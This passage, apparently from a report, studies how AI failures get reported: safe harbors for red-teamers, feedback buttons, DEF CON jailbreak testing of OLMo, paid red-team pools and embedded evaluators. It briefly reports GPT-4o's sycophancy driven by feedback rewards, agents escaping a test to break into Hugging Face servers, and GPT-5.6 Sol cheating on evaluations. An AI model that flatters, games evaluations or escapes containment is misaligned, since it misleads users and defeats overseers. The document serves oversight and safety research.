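Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and would waive any terms of use that forbid their testing. The legal safe harbor would cover all types of failure, including those that the usage policy prohibits. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer an appeal, and restore wrongly suspended accounts. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy, avoid causing harm, report flaws promptly, and keep details confidential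 for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The technical promise is harder to keep because a researcher and a criminal may type the same words. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their access. Independent reviewers could also hear appeals after a suspension. Approval in advance prevents interruptions but favors people with institutional connections. Anyone can use an appeals process, but they remain locked out while they wait.

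OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several other companies would not change their policies until the government made them, and that many legal teams were averse to the risk.

### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt. An adopting company agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, so researchers can't be sure the exemptions protect their access.

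According to HackerOne's guide, adopting the safe harbor framework does not change a program's scope. A company could therefore promise not to sue someone for finding a jailbreak and still reject the report as out of scope. Safe harbor removes one deterrent to testing, but it doesn't assure reporters that they will get a useful answer.

HackerOne's announcement and guide name no company that has adopted the framework. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the framework. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's policy from May 2026, the fields for the AI safe harbor and for HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research are both blank, which doesn't prove that Anthropic refused either one. Anthropic's previous disclosure program, now closed, had the older protection.

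pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found even the older safe harbor, which dates from 2022, at only 171 of the 590 programs (29%) visible to one researcher's account. New programs now get it automatically, but companies have to switch on the AI version, which may well spread more slowly as a result. No one appears to have compared reporting before and after a company adopted either one.

### How these promises differ from aviation immunity

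AI researchers usually report failures to the company that could sue or ban them, whereas pilots report to NASA, which can't punish them. The FAA's own program, in which pilots reported to the agency that could punish them, failed in 1975. Reporting directly to companies can still work, since bug hunters do it in large numbers, but many of them are paid.

Companies also judge researchers' motives. Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether someone acted in good faith, though it generally presumes good faith if they follow its rules. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies not have this power. HackerOne agrees that a company shouldn't decide alone, and says the company can't withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the two sides can't agree, HackerOne tells them to consult standard practice, but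 it names no independent judge. Pilots can better predict how they will be treated, because the FAA published its conditions in advance.

AI safe harbors have to base their exclusions on how researchers behave. The FAA protects only inadvertent violations, but people who test AI models break the rules on purpose, so copying that condition from aviation would exclude all of them. Anthropic's safe harbor, for example, tells researchers not to harm users, keep other people's data or demand payment in exchange for silence. Compliance with these rules is easier to check than a person's motives, although the rules can still exclude someone who exposes private data by accident and reports it late.

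None of these promises can stop prosecutors or other companies from taking legal action. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). Producing some kinds of images is a crime in certain places, even as a test, as Longpre and colleagues point out, and only governments can protect researchers from prosecution for it.

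HackerOne's framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so someone who tests a chatbot may have protection from the firm that sells it but none from the developer of the model inside. A policy like GitHub's would help people who test products made from several companies' parts. GitHub passes on non-identifying details from a report only after it has notified the researcher and the other company has promised not to take legal action. It shares names only with the researcher's written permission. This is closer to NASA's approach than a plain promise not to sue would be.

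## Feedback buttons and public reporting of AI failures

Ordinary users seldom need a safe harbor to report a bad answer, because AI companies invite complaints with a thumbs-down button. Far more people can use that button than will enter a bug bounty, but companies promise much less in return for a click than for a bounty report.

### What happens to a click

A thumbs-down usually opens a small window where the user can pick a reason or write a comment. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic doesn't normally train on business customers' conversations, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, but if someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

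Gemini users can turn off the setting that saves their activity. If they then send feedback, Google still collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

Someone whose chatbot gave bad advice about an illness or a marriage therefore has to share that conversation to complain about it. In the simple model of the reporter's decision, this raises the effort c, most of all for some of the failures that developers most need to hear about. Some employees can't use the feedback buttons at all, because Anthropic lets the owners of business accounts switch them off.

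Google states that specially trained teams review feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise on their pages that a person will read it. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before it uses the feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. This protects privacy, but as at NASA, the people studying a failure can't contact the person who reported it. A company that wants to measure repeat reporting has to count each user's reports before it removes the link to their identity.

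Companies can then combine the clicks to compare the share of thumbs-up ratings for two versions of a model, or to train a model to give more of the kinds of answers people approve of. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used ChatGPT feedback about false answers, along with other labeled data, to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts than its predecessor. But users who had flagged those answers had no way of knowing that their clicks had helped.

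Someone is assigned to each bug bounty report and usually answers it, but users who write comments about a chatbot rarely get a reply. Of the 152 ChatGPT users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments, 17 said they had received any follow-up from OpenAI, and 15 of those were satisfied with it. Only 29% of the 152 agreed that OpenAI had addressed their reason for writing. Almost half neither agreed nor disagreed, probably because they had no way to tell.

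### How often people click

Google's software developers rated very few answers from the company's internal coding assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 developers had about 36,000 exchanges with the assistant. The developers rated about 200 of these exchanges, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the developers didn't rate anything.

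The developers complained to the assistant instead. A language model classed about 7% of the exchanges as containing a negative message from the developer, such as a demand to fix code that still didn't work. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. That implies around 2,100 complaints, or ten for every click of either kind. People who have just typed "this doesn't work" may feel they have already reported the problem.

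*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 227,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in August 2022. About 31% of users gave some feedback, and they rated roughly 4% of the chatbot's messages, about seven times the rate at Google. These users had come to try an experimental chatbot and had agreed to share their conversations for research, whereas Google's developers were trying to get work done. Google's lower rate is probably the better guide to everyday products, though it comes from a single company's staff.

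Surveys give a much higher figure. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, and just over half of those said they did so at least every other time they used ChatGPT. The researchers had looked for people who gave feedback, so the survey can't show how common such people are, but it is more useful for comparing them with one another. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked a thumb, but they had also had more chances to do so, so this doesn't show that people click more as they gain experience. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment.

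Among the 78 respondents who gave a reason for never sending feedback, 35% hadn't known they could and 27% lacked the time or interest. Only one person thought feedback wouldn't lead to improvements. Japanese medical residents who hadn't reported gave similar reasons.

Nobody appears to have published the share of people who rate an AI product's answer and later rate another. Meta's 31% includes everyone who gave feedback at least once, and Nam and colleagues did not report ratings per person. In the ChatGPT survey, 79% of respondents said they would probably send feedback in the future, but in medicine, stated intentions to report have predicted actual reporting poorly. The companies could calculate the share of repeat raters from their own logs.

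### What a steady count can hide

Total clicks can stay level while the average user clicks less over time. In a hypothetical example, people send 20 thumbs-down clicks per 1,000 users in their first month with a chatbot, then 5 per 1,000 in each later month.

| Month | New users | Returning users | Clicks | Clicks per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 400,000 | 400,000 | 10,000 | 12.5 |
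| June | 300,000 | 800,000 | 10,000 | 9.1 |
| December | 200,000 | 1,200,000 | 10,000 | 7.1 |

The company receives 10,000 complaints every month, but the rate per user has fallen by 43%, and each person's rate fell by three-quarters after the first month. If the company looks only at the total, it might conclude that its users are as willing to report as ever. The total would also drop if the company stopped attracting new users. To predict that drop, it would need to follow people who joined in the same month.

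Even a falling rate per user may mean that the chatbot is failing less, rather than that people have given up reporting. A company could check by looking for complaints in a sample of conversations, as Nam and colleagues did. If users were telling the chatbot it was wrong as often as before but clicking the feedback buttons less, they would have become less willing to report.

The positive share of ratings has a similar weakness. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled 563,612 ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The positive share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Better models probably explain part of this. But with thumbs-up clicks unchanged, a 39% fall in thumbs-down clicks would have produced the whole rise, whether because Claude failed less or because disappointed users stopped clicking. The researchers drew about 43,000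 ratings for each full month regardless of how many people had clicked, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Unhappy users may also leave altogether. At Google, developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, so most of the difference between those who stayed and those who left had other causes. Still, when dissatisfied people leave, the remaining users' ratings look better even if the product hasn't changed.

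### How accurate the clicks are

Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge BlenderBot 3's messages independently of the users' ratings. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided.

| What the user clicked | Messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Like | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Dislike: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Dislike: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
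| Dislike: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Dislike: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of the messages that users disliked, when the four kinds of dislike are weighted by their numbers. A dislike is still informative, because crowdworkers judged disliked messages bad about three times as often as unrated ones. A like adds much less, since most unrated messages were good too.

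A user may be right even when a crowdworker disagrees. For example, the crowdworker may not know which film the user was asking about. An earlier analysis, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), found that crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes for a smaller version of the chatbot. The gap between the two results suggests that measured accuracy depends heavily on which messages the judges see and what they are asked. A company would be unwise to treat each thumbs-down as a confirmed failure.

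### Approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff could tell something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. They started restoring the previous version on Monday.

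OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the model's training. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

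Whatever caused the flattery, approval ratings also failed to catch it before release. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users, and the results looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers' few, vague remarks were rough failure reports about a problem that the ratings could not detect.

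A rating records whether someone liked an answer, while a failure report describes what went wrong. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for an opinion of their business plans. A candid version gets 700 thumbs-up ratings. A new, flattering version gets 800, along with 10 written complaints that it praised an absurd plan. Approval rises by 10 percentage points and the complaints barely affect it, but anyone who read them would have a good reason to delay the release.

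Sharma and colleagues found the same problem in users' ratings of Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or by writing a breakup message for someone to send unchanged. Users rated the flagged conversations above average, and also gave above-average ratings where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often with signs of regret. This is good evidence that users give low ratings when they recognize harm, but sometimes rate harmful conversations highly when they don't.

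OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, during the weekend when it discovered the problem, so feedback was useful once the update reached the public. The company has not said whether clicks or written complaints helped more. It has since planned to let volunteers try some models before release and give direct feedback, which should bring in more descriptions of failures than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can.

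### Telling players what came of a report

Online games have report buttons on a similar scale, and some game companies tell players when a report leads to a penalty. In September 2017, Blizzard was emailing such notices to players of its team shooter *Overwatch* and working on notices inside the game (Game Informer's *Overwatch Developer Update Tackles Rising Community Toxicity Problem* (2017)). It added the in-game notices that December. By late January, players' reports had risen by 20% and incidents of abusive chat in competitive matches had fallen by 17%, according to Dot Esports' *Toxic Overwatch players on YouTube beware*.

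If all the reports had concerned abusive chat and the fall had applied to every match, reports per incident would have risen by about 45%, since 1.20 divided by 0.83 is 1.45. But the notices may not have caused that rise. Console players had recently gained in-game reporting, which could explain a decent part of the change, according to Game Informer's *Blizzard Is Aggressively Pursuing Eliminating Toxicity In Overwatch* (2018). Blizzard had also begun warning players who were close to a ban, which could have reduced the abuse. Some reporters were already getting emails, so for them the notices replaced one kind of reply with a more visible one, much like the Swedish trial of fuller letters to doctors.

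Blizzard's figures don't show whether the extra reports were accurate. Most of its 480,000 penalties up to September 2017 resulted from player reports, so the reports identified many offenders. But the share of reports that were valid depends on the total sent. Penalties from reports would equal at least about a quarter of 1 million reports, but less than 5% of 10 million.

The notices might have improved accuracy by showing players which reports succeed. Someone who gets a notice after reporting racial abuse, but never after reporting a teammate for playing badly, has a reason to report abuse more and bad play less. The notices could also discourage players whose reports were reasonable but lacked enough evidence. Blizzard could have tested for these effects by sending notices to randomly chosen players, then comparing them with the other players on how often they reported again and how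 many of their reports it upheld.

AI companies would find it harder to send such notices than game companies, which can ban a player and notify everyone who reported that player the same day. When a chatbot gives a false answer, there is no one to ban, and the fix may come months later in a new model that only makes the error less common. An honest notice to everyone who flagged wrong drug doses might say that the new model gets such questions right more often. The company could send it through users' accounts without showing their names to the staff who review feedback.

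### A legal duty to reply

The European Union requires replies to some online reports. Article 16 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to give people an easy electronic way to report content they consider illegal. If the report includes electronic contact details, the service must confirm receipt without undue delay. It must also tell the person what it decided, how to challenge the decision, and whether it used automation to decide. These rules provide most of feedback closure, even when the service refuses to act.

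Article 16 probably doesn't cover most chatbot failures. An invented court case or a flattering answer isn't usually illegal content. The article also concerns stored information that users provide, which doesn't describe a private chat well because the company's own model wrote the answer. Article 16 more plausibly applies when someone publishes a chat through a shared link, builds a custom chatbot that the company hosts for others, or posts AI-generated text on a social network. Courts and regulators could still apply it to chatbots more broadly.

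The duty doesn't by itself show whether replies lead people to report again. The act requires services to publish how many Article 16 notices they receive, but a total can't show how many came from people who had reported before.

### Reporting outside the company

People can also report AI failures to someone other than the developer. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects accounts of harm or near harm from AI systems. Anyone can submit one, usually by sending a link to a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. Submitters can see the result on the site, but the editors can't fix the AI system involved.

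Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The number of submissions is different, because several can describe one incident and editors reject some. The increase could come from more failures, more news coverage or more work by the editors. The database publicly names many of its submitters and ranks them by how much they contribute, which gives them recognition and makes repeat reporting unusually easy to measure. However, its most active contributors have included its own editors, so a fair count of volunteers would have to exclude them.

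SB 53, a California law on advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report "critical safety incidents". These include injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Most of the failures users notice, such as false answers or bad advice, wouldn't qualify.

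The law also treats the public's reports as less important than developers' reports. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, and it doesn't have to reply to members of the public who send them. By contrast, large developers must give certain staff an anonymous way to raise serious concerns internally, and must update them every month on the investigation and any action taken.

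The office's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, so as of early December 2026 the law had not yet required any public count of incidents. The summaries will combine reports and remove names, so unless the office publishes more, they won't show whether members of the public who reported once did so again.

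## External red-teaming programs

Unlike a company with a feedback button, the organizer of a red-teaming program can decide in advance which testers to recruit, how to pay them, and how to respond to them. At a public event, anyone who turns up can attack a model for prizes, and judges respond on the spot. A company with a paid pool hires crowdworkers or specialists and typically pays them whether or not anyone uses their findings. Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months but belong to outside organizations that publish findings under their own names.

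### Two days at DEF CON

In August 2024, hackers at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, spent two days testing OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and prepared 200 reports. Some people filed several, so well over half of the participants probably filed none. The organizers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

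Participants had to show that the model contradicted its documentation, which the organizers had deliberately filled with claims too ambitious to be true. Judges assessed whether the problem mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted a documented claim. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner in the safety program, UL Research Institutes, so the developer helped judge reports about its own model. Volunteers helped participants argue their case.

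A single harmful answer rarely proved a flaw. If the documentation says that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, someone who sends 300 should expect about three harmful answers, which wouldn't contradict the claim. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so the judges could also see the refusals.

A full review of a report was like a small peer review, so the judges gave each report a quick check first and went further only if it passed. Most reports failed this check, most commonly because they gave a single example of a known type of failure. Even at 15 minutes each, 200 reports would take 50 hours. The organizers had planned the event in three months and combined four pieces of software, so they also had to run a help desk. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without this in-person help. That is a problem for anyone who wants to run a similar event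 online, where the number of reports can grow much faster than the number of helpers.

### Small prizes and changing rules

One participant, a security engineer, first submitted single prompts that produced harmful answers, and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. During the first day, the judges added a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside a $500 prize for showing a systematic failure. Many jailbreaks followed, and at the end of the day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. The engineer was frustrated again, but after several discussions with the judges he produced broader evidence and won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus.

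He earned $2,350 in total, so the remaining $350 equals seven of the small prizes. His total was almost a third of all the money paid.

McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would not have persisted without both the early payments and the stricter rule that followed. They watched it happen, so their opinion deserves some weight. But the judges also spent time explaining what would count, which may have mattered as much as the money. The account also doesn't include hackers who left in annoyance when the rules changed. Still, it suggests that a rejection is easier to take when the reporter learns what to do next. Ordinary users who send an out-of-scope report often aren't told.

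Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. The model's documentation implied that it supported all common uses. The judges changed the documentation during the event to rule out legal advice, so the reporter could see the result almost immediately. The model itself didn't change, however, and could still invent a court case. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes such harm much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because a lawyer who doesn't check whether a case exists is unlikely to check a model's documentation.

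While reviewing other reports, the judges found that the organizers had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected, which made jailbreaks easier.

Participants also earned credit on Bugcrowd, the bounty platform that handled the reports. A better record there gives bounty hunters access to more programs, and McGregor and colleagues say this motivated some people to report. Bugcrowd could use its account data to check whether the event had any lasting effect. It could count how many of the 495 participants reported an AI flaw in the following year, and compare those who won a small prize with those whose similar reports just missed one.

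### Paid pools and their busiest members

In a paid red-teaming pool, a few people can produce most of the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on language models that Anthropic collected from 324 crowdworkers. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else.

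If some of those 50 people left, the company could offer their tasks to other workers, though it would have more trouble replacing their skill. Losing them would therefore probably reduce the number of attacks less than losing star hunters would hurt a bug bounty. A large number of attacks may also lack variety. One person's 620 attacks may be variations on a few ideas, and a collection written mostly by 50 people will reflect what they consider harmful.

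The method of payment affects when people stop. Someone who earns a flat fee for each task has a reason to come back as long as the work lasts, even without hearing what happened to earlier findings, but has little reason to keep searching once the easy failures run out. The restricted jailbreak bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic pay only for success, so an approved tester can work for days and earn nothing. A company could reduce both problems by paying an hourly rate plus a bonus for each new type of failure.

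To show whether a pool or contest keeps its testers, the organizer would need to publish how many people it admitted, how many submitted anything and how many returned for the next round.

### The strain of the work

Red-teamers who test for the worst content have to provoke it, sometimes by playing someone who wants to do harm, and then read it whenever they succeed. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) argues that this combination can damage testers' mental health and that companies should treat that risk as a workplace safety problem.

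*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on red-teamers themselves and relied on research on content moderators, emergency responders and others who repeatedly face distressing material. The comparison is reasonable, but it can't show how common psychological harm is among red-teamers. Unlike content moderators, who judge what other people have written, red-teamers have to imagine the abuse first, which could make the work either more upsetting or easier to control.

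Pendse and colleagues base their proposed protections on the practices of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Actors, for example, often have a routine for stepping out of a role after a performance. A red-teamer who has spent the afternoon posing as an abuser might benefit from a similar routine. Pendse and colleagues argue for adapting such practices but did not test them, so their paper is weak evidence about which ones would help red-teamers or keep them in the job.

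In the simple model of the reporter's decision, strain increases the effort c, possibly a little more with each session. Higher pay can offset this for a while, but it doesn't make the work less harmful. If the people who test for child abuse or encouragement of suicide leave soonest, the company also loses experienced testers where it needs them most. Volunteers and crowdworkers are more exposed than employees in one respect, because they get only the support the organizer chooses to provide.

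A company with a large pool of testers could easily test some protections. For example, it might let a randomly chosen half change topics every week while the others stay on one topic, then compare the two groups' distress and the share of each still testing after three months. It should also compare what the groups find, since testers who change topics every week have less time to become expert in any of them.

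### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The company that hosts embedded evaluators decides how much they can see, and it has a say in how much they can publish.

When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR (2026) understood this as a check for confidential information and said that it had not changed its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Anthropic had a veto over a METR review of part of its August risk report but made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

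According to METR, neither company used its power to change a conclusion. This is reassuring, but evaluators who know a company has a veto may soften a draft before sharing it.

Anthropic gave up the veto for METR in autumn 2026, though it can still require redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

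METR had been working at Anthropic since August. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

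METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its conclusion but little of the supporting evidence. According to a note at the top, Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

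The British parliament's business and science committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking to see the report in confidence by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish something but doesn't rule out showing it to a committee privately.

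NASA's aviation reporting system hides who reported a problem but can publish what they saw. With METR's assessment, the public knows who did the reporting but can't see much of the evidence. The conclusion is still useful because Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing something that worried members of parliament. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, which another evaluator can't check without similar access.

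### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms were narrower than Altman had promised, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

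| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
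| What the evaluator may say about redactions | That they occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, sent a team of six. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. That right matters because Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are restricted. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. An employee would therefore find it hard to raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

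Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the Apollo statement that contains this condition. The case for it is reasonable, since employees can be wrong and a published rumor would be unfair to the company. But it works badly for concerns that only one or two people know about, which interviews are best at uncovering. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may still report the refusal.

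Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the program fell short of Altman's pledge.

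Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in more detail. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee.

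Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Its reports reach the people who can fix a problem, but the public may hear less about them.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it published in September already included time to fix findings before they became public, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay protects users if the developer can fix the flaw in the meantime. Many problems with a model's behavior have no quick fix, so a delay may only keep users from learning about them. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* similarly separates flaws that have a specific, feasible fix from most behavioral problems. Transluce reports the fixable flaws to the developer first, much as security researchers do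 with software vulnerabilities.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Before any of the four assessments began, OpenAI fired three of its own safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings on October 2. A week later, OpenAI attributed them to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

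The researchers disagree, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

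Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule about confidential information while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI has not been specific about what the researchers did. Without the policy, the messages and a record of how the company treated similar breaches by other staff, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

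Other employees have to decide what to do without that information too. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. This could happen even if OpenAI did nothing wrong. Employees who know that colleagues lost their jobs, and that one of them links this to contact with an evaluator, may avoid all evaluators if the limits seem unclear. Dutch air traffic controllers similarly reported less after a prosecution.

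### Why dependence matters

A bug hunter who angers one company can usually look for flaws somewhere else, but an employee may lose a salary, shares and colleagues. In the simple model, a first report has an expected value of 15 and takes an effort of 10. If losing the job counts as a loss of 1,000, the employee stays silent once the perceived chance of dismissal exceeds 0.5%. For a concern ten times as important, with a value of 150, that threshold rises to 14%. Employees who fear dismissal are therefore likely to withhold minor and uncertain concerns first, while still reporting the most alarming ones. A company could mistake this for a healthy culture because staff would still be raising some serious problems.

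Outside evaluators can also have a lot to lose, because they need access above all and only the company can provide it. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second, broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce's six weeks began in early December, so it may be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second assessment. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the company, but the evaluator still depends on it for access.

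Evaluators have published unwelcome facts despite this dependence. METR reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup, and in November that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. These reports are good evidence that METR is willing to criticize companies that give it access, but they can't show what an evaluator decided to leave out or never asked to see.

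The problem would be smaller if several companies needed evaluators, since an organization that lost access to one could work with another. A law requiring access would reduce it further, because a company could no longer end the work over a report it disliked.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

A fall in safety reports at OpenAI after October 2026 could have causes other than fear, so a better test would compare the incidents employees report with a separate record of what went wrong. OpenAI already monitors its internal use of models, and METR noted in June that this monitoring had uncovered relevant incidents. If the monitors flagged 100 incidents a month both before and after the dismissals, but the number that employees also reported fell from 30 to 15, that would be much stronger evidence of a chilling effect, especially if the share reported at another developer stayed the same. Comparing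 developers might understate the effect, because staff at other companies also heard about the dismissals.

The content of the reports could help show whether any drop in reporting comes from fear or from obedience. OpenAI presumably wants its staff to be more careful with sensitive material, so fewer reports containing it might only mean that people are following the policy. Reports that contain nothing confidential should continue at the old rate. If those fell too, the dismissals would have discouraged reporting that the company says it wants.

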